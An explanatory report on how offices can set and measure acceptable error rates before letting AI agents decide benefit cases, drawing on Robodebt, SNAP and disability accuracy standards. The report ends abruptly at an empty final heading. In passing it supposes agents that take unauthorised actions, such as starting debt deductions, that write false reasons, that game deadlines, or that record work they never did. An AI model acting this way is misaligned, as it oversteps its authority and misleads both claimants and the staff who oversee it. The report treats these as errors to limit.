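# Setting acceptable error rates before AI agents make administrative decisions

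## What is handed over and what must be specified first

An organisation makes an administrative decision when it applies rules to one person's case. Examples include granting a housing benefit, refusing a permit, suspending a pension, reclaiming an overpayment and ruling on an insurance claim. Any office that makes many of these decisions gets some wrong. Public bodies and other large organisations are beginning to pass this casework to software built on language models. Before they do, they have to decide which errors they will tolerate and how often.

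Deciding a single American unemployment insurance claim can require both calculation and judgment. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a worker files a claim explaining how the job ended, and the state agency asks the former employer for its account, which may contradict the worker's. An adjudicator then checks whether the worker earned enough in the qualifying period and whether the job ended through no fault of the worker's. The earnings check is mostly arithmetic, but determining fault can mean weighing two conflicting accounts. The law also counts some resignations, such as leaving to care for a sick relative, as blameless.

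### Programs, scores and agents

A fixed-rule program applies rules that a programmer has written, such as "refuse if declared income exceeds the threshold." The same input always produces the same output, so a mistake in the code affects everyone whose case meets the faulty condition, but an auditor can find it by reading the code.

Most of the decision tools that public agencies have built from personal data predict risk, according to the literature reviewed in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026). A statistical model learns patterns from past cases and sorts people by the risk they seem to present. The resulting score is a prediction and does not settle anyone's eligibility. A household with a high score for undeclared income may be fully entitled to its benefit, and someone still has to look at the file or decide what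 happens to people above a certain score.

An agent is a language model that works through a case in several steps, using tools such as record searches, forms and payment systems. Suppose a woman renewing a benefit encloses a letter saying that her employer cut her hours in March. An agent can read the letter, look up her payroll record, find that it does not match the letter, write to ask for a payslip, recalculate her entitlement and release the payment. A person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) distinguishes agents in this way from earlier tools that mainly respond when prompted.

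Casework looks well suited to AI agents. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) note that public-sector tasks tend to be clearly documented, consistently structured and repetitive. They also point out that an agent makes many small discretionary choices, such as which information to include and how to present it. In the renewal above, the agent accepted neither the letter nor the payroll record until it had a payslip. Another run of the same model on the same file might have trusted the payroll record and refused the renewal. Because that choice isn't written in the code, an office has to run the agent on cases and count the outcomes.

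### Degrees of delegation

An office can hand over more or less of the work to an agent. In drafting, the agent summarises the file or writes the letter, and a member of staff decides. In recommending, the agent also proposes an outcome, which a member of staff accepts or overrules. In deciding with referral, the agent settles some cases and refers the others to staff. The fraction of cases it settles without referral is the autonomous share. In deciding alone, the autonomous share is 100%, and staff see a case only if somebody complains or appeals.

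These degrees are less distinct in practice. If the agent's summary leaves out the employer's letter and the caseworker reads only the summary, the caseworker will probably refuse the woman in the example, even though the agent formally only drafted. So drafting needs error checks too, though its errors reach the claimant through the caseworker's decision.

Moon and colleagues ran a test near the drafting end with a large Canadian child-welfare agency. Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, read caseworkers' notes to track whether families were meeting the goals in their service plans. The model could help by flagging progress or departures from the plan. It missed developments that took social-work training to recognise, and those were where caseworkers most wanted help. Much stronger models now exist and may not fail in the same way, but an office with such cases would want to test for this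 failure specifically.

### How far governments have gone

The United Arab Emirates has probably set the most ambitious target. In May 2026 its Cabinet adopted a framework for moving at least half of federal services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* (2026). The framework calls for indicators of efficiency and productivity, but the Cabinet's statement does not include an acceptable error rate.

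Delivery is at an earlier stage. Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) reported in September that the first phase went into building skills, surveying services and setting priorities, and that the ministries' own projects would launch in the next phase. Some agents are already running. Middle East AI News, a newsletter written with AI assistance, counts four that the government unveiled in May. In late November the government presented FedAI, its shared platform for building and operating agents, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* reports that 17 outside partners joined the effort two days later. These sources show the government's intentions fairly well but give very little indication of how many individual cases agents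 have decided.

American states have tended to buy tools for specific tasks. According to Blake's Newsweek report *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that analyses cases and flags possible problems in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food benefit that states administer. *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes how machines in Kansas now adjudicate some unemployment claims while staff concentrate on the ones that need judgement. This is deciding with referral, though the machines may well use fixed rules rather than a language model. A state agency cited by Ho and colleagues makes the boldest claim, that its system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules" and cleared a huge backlog in a month. Clearing the backlog shows that the system is fast, but not how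 many of its decisions were right.

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) finds that government use of AI is spreading unevenly and that many pilots have little potential to scale, partly because governments struggle to measure what the pilots achieve. Governments still face pressure to delegate more, partly because of staff cuts. Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026) reports that a US Agriculture Department official, speaking of IT work, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". The OECD working group, whose members are government officials, thinks AI capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

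### Three ways to count errors

An invented benefits office makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It decides 100,000 renewals a year. Of these, 80,000 come from people who are eligible and 20,000 from people who are not. Each renewal is a plain yes or no, with no part payments. Before any agent arrives, staff produce these results:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 77,600 | 2,400 | 80,000 |
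| Ineligible | 1,600 | 18,400 | 20,000 |
| Total | 79,200 | 20,800 | 100,000 |

Staff make 4,000 wrong decisions, or 4% of the total. This error rate combines two very different kinds of mistake. Three narrower measures separate them.

The wrongful refusal rate is the share of eligible people whom the office refuses, suspends or underpays. Here it is 2,400 out of 80,000, or 3%. The wrongful approval rate is the share of ineligible people whom the office approves or overpays. Here it is 1,600 out of 20,000, or 8%. The false-flag share is the share of people flagged as ineligible by the office or its system who are in fact eligible. In this office a flag is a refusal, so the share is 2,400 out of 20,800, or about 11.5%.

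The same 2,400 people thus produce two correct error rates, 3% and 11.5%. An eligible applicant has a 3% chance of being wrongly refused, and about one in nine refusal letters goes to someone who should have been approved.

The gap between the two depends heavily on who applies. Write $r$ for the wrongful refusal rate, $a$ for the wrongful approval rate and $p$ for the fraction of applicants who are eligible. Then

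$$\text{false-flag share} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + (1-a)(1-p)}$$

With $r = 0.03$, $a = 0.08$ and $p = 0.8$, this gives the 11.5% above. If 95% of applicants are eligible and the staff's error rates $r$ and $a$ stay the same, the false-flag share rises to 38%, because staff see more eligible people they could refuse by mistake and far fewer ineligible people they could refuse correctly. The proportion of all decisions that are wrong falls from 4% to 3.25%, so an office that tracked only this overall figure would think things had improved.

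Ho and colleagues recount that Michigan's automated fraud detection accused nearly 40,000 applicants for unemployment benefits, and that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The 93% is a false-flag share, here the share of accused applicants who had not committed fraud. It means that about 37,000 people were falsely accused, which is damning on its own. It does not give the chance that an honest applicant would be accused, because that depends on how many honest applicants there were.

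Two error figures for food aid differ widely because they cover different years and count different things. Blake reports that the national SNAP payment error rate, which includes both overpayments and underpayments, was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. Ho and colleagues cite a federal finding that in 2023 nearly half of food-aid denials were improper or lacked adequate notice. The payment error rate covers only households that receive the benefit, so it leaves out families the state wrongly turns away. The denial figure is a share of the people turned away, similar to a false-flag share, but it also includes correct refusals with a defective notice.

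The choice of measure has financial consequences. Under a 2025 federal law, most states with payment error rates of 6% or more will eventually have to pay part of the cost of benefits. A state that tuned an AI tool only to reduce that rate could do so by demanding more proof from everyone, but eligible families could then miss out on benefits. Kevin Thompson, a finance executive whom Blake quotes, expects states to be tempted in roughly this way.

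Two imaginary agents at the invented office show how little the overall figure reveals:

| | Wrongful refusal rate | Wrongful approval rate | False-flag share | All decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3% (2,400 people) | 8% (1,600) | 11.5% | 4% |
| Lenient agent | 1% (800) | 16% (3,200) | 4.5% | 4% |
| Strict agent | 4.5% (3,600) | 2% (400) | 15.5% | 4% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise either agent as 96% accurate, the same as staff. Compared with staff now, the strict agent would cut off 1,200 more eligible people a year, and the lenient one would pay twice as many ineligible people.

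The office can estimate the false-flag share by rechecking a sample of refusals. For the other two measures, it must recheck approvals as well, because otherwise it does not know how many people were eligible and how many were ineligible. Complaints will not provide these numbers, since people who receive money by mistake seldom report it.

### The parts of a specification

An office that wants to use an agent needs a written specification before it tests anything. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), an Urban Institute guide for American state and local agencies, asks for a clear purpose with measures of success, oversight and ownership, attention to known risks, and an audit trail. A specification turns principles like these into numbers and named duties. The office cannot take the numbers from published test scores. Rystrøm and colleagues screened 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks,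 the standard task sets that researchers use to compare systems, and found none that met all their criteria for public-sector use. Ho and colleagues argue that American law already obliges agencies to evaluate such systems.

The parts come in a fixed order because most of them rely on the ones before.

1. Definition of error. The office writes down which outcomes count as wrong. For each test case it also needs a reference answer, the decision that qualified people, working carefully, have settled on as correct.
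2. Staff error rate. The invented office knows its 3% and 8%. Without them, nobody could say whether an agent that wrongly refuses 2% of eligible people would be a step forward or back.
3. Error limit. This is the highest rate of a named kind of error that the organisation will accept, and the organisation fixes it before testing. Each kind needs its own limit, since a single limit of 4% on all decisions would let through the strict agent and the lenient one alike.
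4. Acceptance test. Its pass and fail conditions exist in writing beforehand, and its result decides whether the system may go into use. Conditions that people write after seeing the results tend to fit the results.
5. Referral rule. It states which cases the agent must pass to staff. If the agent settles 60,000 of the 100,000 renewals by itself, the autonomous share is 60%, and the staffing plan has to cover the other 40,000.
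6. Staged start. The office begins with shadow running, in which the agent decides live cases without effect while staff make the decisions that count. Real authority follows in steps.
7. Monitoring. Staff keep rechecking a sample of the agent's decisions, approvals included. A change to the model, the instructions, the data or the process calls for requalification, which means repeating the acceptance test.
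8. Stop rule. This is a condition, fixed beforehand, that suspends the agent's authority when it is met. The office should know in advance who will take over the cases that day.
9. Responsible person. One named official signs the limits, receives the monitoring results and has the power to switch the agent off without first asking the team that built it.

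## Deciding what counts as an error

The invented office's yes-or-no renewals allow two mistakes: refusing someone eligible and approving someone ineligible. Real casework allows more, including some that don't change the outcome. The office needs to name these in its definition of error, because counting wrong outcomes would miss them.

### What can go wrong in one case

In the case of the woman whose employer cut her hours in March, the agent can get the outcome wrong by refusing her. It can also approve her but pay the wrong amount, perhaps because it used her February wages. Amounts need a tolerance, since otherwise a ten-cent rounding difference counts the same as a missing month's rent.

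Suppose instead that the agent pays the right amount without obtaining the payslip. If the rules required the payslip, the incomplete file is also an error.

The decision letter can leave out the reasons or give false ones. Without reasons, the woman cannot tell what she would have to prove on appeal. A false reason may be worse, because it leads her to dispute the wrong thing. A language model can easily produce one, such as a sentence about a payslip it never received.

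A correct approval can come too late. If it arrives three weeks after a claimant's old award ran out, she has gone three weeks without money. The office has to define when processing time starts and what stops it. Otherwise, an agent could meet every deadline by requesting one more document to stop the count.

An agent can take an unauthorised action even if it gets the renewal right. It might write to her employer when the office's rules allow it to ask only her, or start deducting an old overpayment that it noticed while handling the renewal.

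An agent can also leave work undone without reporting it. Suppose her letter mentions a new baby, which would raise her benefit, but the agent renews at the old rate and never opens the second task. This is hard to detect because the file looks finished and the woman may not know she was owed more.

Finally, the agent can follow its instructions exactly when the instructions themselves break the law.

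When one case contains several of these errors, such as a refusal that is wrong, late and falsely explained, the office should record each of them. It should not add the different kinds into one total, because that would hide important differences, just as the 4% figure hid the difference between the strict and lenient agents.

The same kind of error can have different causes. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists several causes of wrong automated decisions, including poor training data, rules that misstate the law, inaccurate facts about the person and staff who misread a recommendation, and any of these could lead to a wrong refusal. The office needs to know the kind of error to measure the problem, but it can't fix the problem without also knowing the cause.

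### Right decisions on incomplete files

The American disability benefits system has an established way of counting errors that do not change the outcome. State agencies decide claims for the federal Social Security Administration, whose regulation *Performance accuracy standard* distinguishes two measures. Decisional accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, and performance accuracy is the share of cases that do not have to go back to the state agency for more evidence or a corrected decision.

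The regulation gives the example of medical evidence that should have been in the file but is missing, which counts as a performance error even if including it would not change the result. Performance accuracy is therefore the stricter measure, and the regulation sets a target of 97% for it and 99% for decisions.

An error can be worth counting even if it harmed nobody. Suppose the agent at the invented office skips a required payslip in 10,000 renewals and relies on the applicants' letters. If 98% of the letters are accurate, about 200 of those renewals come out wrong. If accuracy then falls to 94%, perhaps because a large employer starts sending muddled letters, the number rises to 600, although the agent hasn't changed what it does. An office that counted missing payslips would already have found 10,000 errors and had time to correct the agent.

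If reviewers treated every additional document as desirable, the measure could lead the agent to demand more proof from everyone, which is also a risk with the food-aid payment error rate. The words "should have been in the file" guard against this, as long as the office has written down which evidence each type of case requires.

Neither measure tests the rules themselves. A reviewer who checks files against an unlawful rule can find them complete and correctly decided, and something like this could have happened in Australia.

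### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government used an automated fixed-rule program, later known as Robodebt, to claim back social security payments. A person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office held employers' figures for longer periods, often a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided the tax office figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove they had reported all their income. If they did not, the department demanded repayment.

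Suppose a man earned $1,300 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or $16,900 in all. He then lost his job and received a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the second half, truthfully reporting that he had no earnings. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight. Averaging spreads the $16,900 over all 26 fortnights of the year.

| In each of the 13 benefit fortnights | What happened | What averaging assumed |
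|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $650 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $250 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $250 |

He owes nothing, but the apparent debt over 13 fortnights comes to $3,250, or $3,575 with a 10% penalty of the kind that Robodebt added.

Deanna Amato worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit, but the system averaged her earnings over the whole year and produced a debt of $2,754. After she sued, the government recalculated the overpayment as $1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid (2019), which represented her. The government conceded that the debt, the 10% penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were all unlawful, the Canberra Times reported.

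Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but few recipients did. Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit records for the later Royal Commission, writes in Austaxpolicy that among recipients with earnings, the share whose income was stable over a year ranged from under 3% on youth payments to 5–10% on parenting payments.

The department had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 files with income discrepancies for each year, and they could ask employers for records. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a campaign group's compilation from the inquiry's report, the new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the government later added more years. Recipients had to account for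 earnings from as long as five years earlier, mostly online and with no staff involved. The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) quotes the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, as finding that the early letters lacked a phone number for the compliance team. Many people who complained had not realised that the system would average their income if they did not enter it fortnight by fortnight.

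The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion (all sums are in Australian dollars) from about 433,000 people. It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

Officials had warnings before the scheme started. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, the department responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law because entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income. A policy adviser pointed out that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015, ministers received a paper stating that the plan would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet in March left out averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change, according to the Royal Commission, as quoted in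 the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

The Royal Commission concluded from the pilot that 60% of the planned interventions would probably produce inaccurate debts at full scale. Once the system was running, staff raised concerns, and tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. Meanwhile, senior managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. In April 2017 the Ombudsman found that the scheme complied with the law, but the Royal Commission later established that the departments had deceived the Ombudsman's office. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful, and the scheme ended shortly afterwards.

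In November 2020, on the day set for trial, the government settled a class action by agreeing to pay $112 million, including legal costs, on top of cancelling the debts and refunding what it had collected. The judge who approved that settlement in June 2021 saw little evidence that senior officials had known the system was unlawful. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents. Two members of the class action sought to reopen the case, and in June 2026 the court set aside the 2021 orders and approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million. The new settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion,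 which seems to include the cancelled debts. The government had expected the package of measures containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

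Robodebt could have applied its averaging rule perfectly and still produced invalid debts. A tester who compared its output with that rule would then have reported 100% accuracy. Under the 2021 court declarations, a debt was invalid if the government relied on averaging alone and had no other evidence that the person's earnings were steady. By this definition, every debt that rested on averaging alone was an error, even if the person really had been overpaid. Some members of the class action turned out, on recalculation, to owe at least as much as the government had taken from them. Their original debts were still invalid because the government had demanded the money without evidence that they owed it.

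### Checking the law before measuring a rate

An error rate is the share of decisions that differ from the reference answers. If the people who write those answers apply the same unlawful rule as the system, the error rate will be low. A rate of 2% would then not show how many people the invented office has wronged, so the office has to settle whether its rules are lawful before it measures anything.

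The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on the question accompany the proposal when it goes to other agencies and ministers. It also recommended that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The first two recommendations directly address the failure in 2015, when sound advice existed but Cabinet did not receive it.

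A lawyer from outside the project team should match each of the agent's instructions to the legal provision that permits it. Instructions about missing evidence need particular care. In Robodebt, the government acted unlawfully when it treated a person's failure to explain a discrepancy as proof of a debt.

Unlike Robodebt's method, an agent's can also vary from run to run. Given an annual wage figure and no payslips, an agent might divide the figure by 26 in one run and ask for the payslips in the next. The lawyer should therefore also read a sample of cases the agent has worked through.

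Even a careful legal review can miss something. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes a separate practice called income apportionment. When it was unclear exactly when someone had earned their wages, the benefits agency unlawfully spread the income across two or more payment fortnights. In *Commonwealth Ombudsman public statement regarding OMI Income Apportionment Lawfulness*, Ombudsman Iain Anderson reports that the agency paused about 13,000 debt reviews while it took legal advice, and that the problem might extend to another 87,000 files. An office should expect to repeat its legal check whenever a tribunal or court rejects one of its methods.

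### Cases with more than one defensible answer

Some decisions seem to have no correct answer to test against because they are partly matters of judgment, such as whether a worker had good reason to resign or whether repaying a debt would cause hardship. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, cite evidence that disability benefit results differ markedly between officials. If two careful officials would decide the same file differently, an "error" by the agent may only mean that it agreed with one official and the testers agreed with the other.

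This is a fair objection to using a single reference answer, but it does not mean that any answer is acceptable. Landau and colleagues take their definition of a wrong decision from American administrative law, under which a decision can be wrong because it abuses discretion or lacks substantial evidence. Courts are also used to working with ranges. The judge who approved the 2026 Robodebt settlement asked whether $548.5 million fell within the range of reasonable outcomes, not whether it was the one correct sum.

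The invented office can define such a range for each test case. Suppose a woman owes $1,200 from an honest overpayment and asks the office to waive the debt. Her file contains an eviction notice. Five experienced caseworkers decide separately and write down their reasons. Two waive the whole debt, two waive half and collect the rest at $10 a week, and one demands full repayment now. When they compare notes, the fifth realises he missed the eviction notice and withdraws his answer. The range consists of the full waiver and the half waiver with instalments.

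An agent that demands immediate repayment has made an error. An agent that waives the debt because it confused the debtor's savings with someone else's has also made an error, even though a waiver is within the acceptable range. The caseworkers need to discuss their judgments with each other, because disagreement among staff does not make every view defensible, and some of the variation between officials is probably error.

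The approach has two weaknesses. First, the range of acceptable decisions can become so wide that no agent could fail. If the caseworkers would accept anything from a full waiver to immediate repayment, the case tests only the agent's reasoning, and the office has little basis for letting it decide such cases alone. Second, an agent can stay within the range every time and still change policy. Where staff split evenly between full and half waivers, an agent that always chose the half waiver would make no individual errors but would end full waivers at that office. The office therefore has to check the pattern across many cases as well as each decision.

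### Severity, percentages and zero limits

The kind of error does not settle how much it matters. A renewal that arrives a day late and one that arrives two months late are both late, but only the second is likely to cost someone their home. So the office records a severity for each error alongside its kind. Four levels are probably enough:

| Level | Effect | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Nobody's money or rights change | A correct approval lacks a required payslip | Percentage |
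| Moderate | The office can fully repair a small loss or short delay | A renewal pays $20 a month too little | Percentage |
| Serious | Someone loses a benefit or faces a large debt | An eligible woman loses her benefit and falls behind on rent before her appeal succeeds | Low percentage |
| Critical | The office exceeds its powers or causes harm that it cannot undo | The office seizes a tax refund for a debt that it has no lawful basis to claim | Zero |

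The office should count the harm from wrongful approvals too. If it overpays a man for a year and then asks for the money back, he may face a serious debt through no fault of his own.

A percentage limit suits errors that the office can reduce only by making something else worse. With the same evidence and the same agent, reducing wrongful refusals usually increases wrongful approvals, and compiling fuller files slows decisions. Wrong outcomes, wrong amounts, incomplete files, missing reasons and lateness all involve such trade-offs, so the office has to choose how often it will accept each one.

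The limit for false reasons, unauthorised actions and unlawful rules should be zero, however minor the case, because the office gains nothing worth having by tolerating them. The limit for work left undone depends on whether the agent claims to have done it. If the agent overlooks the new baby, the office can count the omission towards a percentage. But if it records that it processed the baby's details when it did not, the limit should be zero, because staff rely on those records to find every other kind of error.

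A zero limit means that the office suspends the agent's authority over a type of action after one confirmed error, until someone has found the cause. It does not mean that the office expects the error never to happen, which no test of ordinary size could show. The office can also make some of these errors much harder to commit. For example, an agent whose login does not give it access to the debt recovery system cannot start deductions there, whatever it concludes about an old overpayment.

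Some wrong outcomes also belong at the critical level, such as stopping a benefit that pays for someone's home oxygen. Setting a limit of zero would not guarantee that none occur, because any decision-maker, human or machine, can misjudge a difficult file. If the office cannot accept even one such mistake by the agent, it should not let the agent stop that benefit.

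## Measuring how often staff get decisions wrong

An office cannot choose sensible limits for an agent until it knows how often its own staff make each kind of error. Managers usually have figures for complaints, appeals and processing times, but none of these is an error rate. To get one, the office has to take a sample of old cases and decide them again.

### Deciding closed cases again

The hypothetical office should choose closed renewal cases at random, because a manager who picks them by hand tends to pick the memorable ones. Only about a fifth of its decisions are refusals, so it samples 1,000 approvals and 1,000 refusals separately. Whether that is enough depends on how precise the estimated error rates must be.

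Two experienced people then decide each case again, without seeing each other's answers. They work from the file as it stood on the day of the original decision. A clerk first removes the outcome, the decision letter and the caseworker's notes, because a reviewer who knows that a colleague refused the claim may well look for reasons to justify it.

When staff are mostly right, two people should review each case, because a single reviewer's mistakes can distort the measured error rate. Suppose staff get 4% of cases wrong and a single reviewer gets 3% wrong. The reviewer will catch nearly all the real errors but will also mark about 3% of the correct decisions as errors, so the measured rate will be nearly 7%. Two such reviewers, if they make their mistakes independently, will disagree on about 6% of cases. They should discuss those cases and refer any they cannot settle to a third person.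 Where several answers are defensible, they should record the range. The office should also report how often the reviewers disagreed at first, because a measured staff error rate of 4% means little if they disagreed on 15% of cases.

The invented office might get these results:

| | Rechecked | Found wrong | All such decisions in the year | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 1,000 | 20 | 79,200 | 1,584 |
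| Refusals | 1,000 | 115 | 20,800 | 2,392 |

The reviewers found 135 errors in 2,000 files, or 6.75%. This overstates the office's error rate, because refusals make up half the sample but only a fifth of the office's decisions. Scaling each row up to the full year gives 3,976 wrong decisions in 100,000, or about 4%. It also gives a wrongful refusal rate of 3% and a wrongful approval rate of 8%, the figures the office started with.

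Each type of error that doesn't change the outcome should be reported separately, with its own denominator. For example, missing reasons should be counted as a share of refusal letters, and late decisions as a share of all decisions. Reviewers also can't find facts that were never recorded in the file, such as a new baby the caseworker didn't ask about, so someone should check with the claimants in a small part of the sample.

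The federal food-aid programme, SNAP, has a permanent system of this kind. According to FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, states review a random sample of participating households each year, and the federal agency independently reviews some of them again. The second review is needed because the states are checking their own work. Under the liability rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, the agency adjusts a state's error rate upwards if the state completes less than 98% of its required sample, so states can't improve their figures by leaving awkward cases unfinished.

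### Why appeals are a poor substitute

Appeals and complaints provide almost no information about wrongful approvals, and the error rate that appeals suggest for refusals depends on who appeals. Appeals are still a tempting measure because the office already has the results.

Appeals alone can't show how often an office wrongly refuses people, because they don't show how many of those who didn't appeal were wrongly refused. The invented office wrongly refuses 2,400 people and rightly refuses 18,400, so 11.5% of its refusals are wrong. Suppose 10% of the first group and 2% of the second appeal, making 608 appeals. If the tribunal decides every one correctly, it overturns 240, which is 39% of the appeals but only 1.2% of all refusals. A critic could cite the 39% as the office's error rate, and the office could cite the 1.2%.

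Appeal results can also reflect decisions made years earlier. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, cite a finding that as of 2017 injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a disability appeal to end. A reversal also does not prove that the first official misjudged the file if the tribunal heard evidence the official never had.

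Appeals become an even less reliable measure of error when an agent takes over from staff. If the agent writes more persuasive refusal letters than staff did, fewer people will appeal, and the office will seem to have improved even if it refuses the same people. Appeals are still useful for finding unlawful rules, as when tribunals rejected the income averaging used in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

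### Standards that already apply to human decisions

American disability benefits have had a numerical accuracy standard since 1981. The Social Security Administration's *Standards of performance* (1981) sets state agencies a target of 97% for performance accuracy and a minimum acceptable level of 90.6%. A state that falls slightly short of the target faces no penalty, but if it falls below the minimum, the federal government can take over some or all of its disability work. Between the two figures, a federal official negotiates intermediate goals with each state, and a state that misses one may get a consultation and an offer of help.

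The system's limit for faulty cases (9.4%) is about three times its target (3%). Having both seems sensible for an agent too, since an office needs one number that triggers suspension and another to work towards. The standard's weakness is that it combines wrongful grants and wrongful denials in one percentage.

SNAP's error standard applies to payments. The 10.62% error rate for fiscal year 2025 represents $10.1 billion in improper payments, according to the federal agriculture department (USDA, 2026). Rates differ greatly between states, and News From The States gives South Dakota's as the lowest, at 2.47%, and Idaho's as 3.85%. Nebraska, at 5.9%, was one of only ten states below the 6% threshold, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025*.

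*What to Know About the SNAP PER*, from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, notes that the SNAP payment error rate is a share of dollars. If an office pays a total of $200,000 to 1,000 households and overpays ten of them by $600 each, its error rate is 1% by cases but 3% by dollars. An AI agent's case error rate is therefore not directly comparable with a dollar-weighted rate for staff.

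SNAP's measured error rate leaves out small errors. *SNAP Quality Control Error Tolerance Threshold for FY 2026* (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, 2025) sets the tolerance at $58 a month, though any payment to an ineligible household counts. USDA figures show that the tolerance was $5 until 1999, $50 in 2013 and $37 in 2014. A $45 error counted in 2014 but not in 2013, so the measured rate could have risen without staff doing anything differently. For the same reason, an office has to apply one tolerance to both its staff and its agent.

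Under the 2025 law, a state with an error rate of 6% or more will pay 5%, 10% or 15% of its benefit costs, depending on its rate, in most cases from as early as October 2027. But the rate is an estimate from a sample. The Hamilton Project's *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* argues that a state measured at 8.5% cannot be reliably distinguished from one at 7.1% or 10.9%, yet it would owe twice as much as the state at 7.1%. CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* explains that places with rates of 13.33% or more get an extra year before they pay, which at first spares the District of Columbia and the six worst-performing states. A state at 13.2% would therefore have been better off that year with a slightly higher error rate.

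Congress may still change the timetable. The National Governors Association and eight other bodies representing state and local officials asked for a delay in the *NGA Letter on SNAP Payment Error Rate Penalties* (2026), sent on 3 December. In *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute the day before, Boccia and Turman (2026) oppose a delay, arguing that it would let high-error states keep billing federal taxpayers for improper benefits.

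*Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) reports that SNAP caseloads fell by 10% between June 2025 and April 2026, even though unemployment rose slightly. Some commentators blame the penalties. Finding out whether states are turning away eligible families requires rechecking refusals, because the fall alone doesn't show this.

### What the 44% figure counts

SNAP does recheck refusals. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service published a "case and procedural error rate" of 44% for fiscal year 2022. A refusal, termination or suspension counts as an error if the decision was wrong, if the notice was unclear or late, or if staff did not follow the procedure properly. Magesh and colleagues write that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, but this widely repeated figure includes procedural errors as well as wrong decisions.

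The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the 2023 figure of 44.5%. The faults overlap, so they add up to more than the total:

| What reviewers checked | Share of cases with a fault |
|---|---|
| The decision itself | 17% inaccurate, 2% "insufficient" |
| Content of the notice | 22% |
| Timing of the action | 16% early or late |
| Timing of the notice | 11% late or never sent |

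About one in six of these decisions (17%) was wrong, which is still a bad rate, and this is the figure to compare with a false-flag share. The other faults matter too, but they do not mean that the family was entitled to food aid. Figures from before fiscal year 2012 are not comparable because reviewers did not yet count procedural faults, according to the Federal Register (2023).

The national rate for 2024 was 43.81%, and state rates ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). A state that sent everybody the same defective letter could have a rate like Georgia's even if most of its decisions were correct, and the total doesn't show whether that happened. South Dakota's result is encouraging because the state also had the lowest payment error rate a year later,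 so at least one state has kept its payments accurate without an unusual number of faulty refusals.

### One average, many caseworkers

An average can also hide large differences between members of staff. Suppose ten caseworkers at the invented office each handle 8,000 renewals from eligible people. Nine of them wrongly refuse 2%, or 160 people each, and the tenth wrongly refuses 12%, or 960. Together they wrongly refuse 2,400 people, which is the office's average of 3%.

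An agent with a wrongful refusal rate of 2.5% would beat that average and still do worse than nine of the ten caseworkers. Retraining the tenth might help more people than buying the agent, though that caseworker may just get the hardest files. To find out, the office has to give the same files to several people, as in the Colorado trial.

### The Colorado trial

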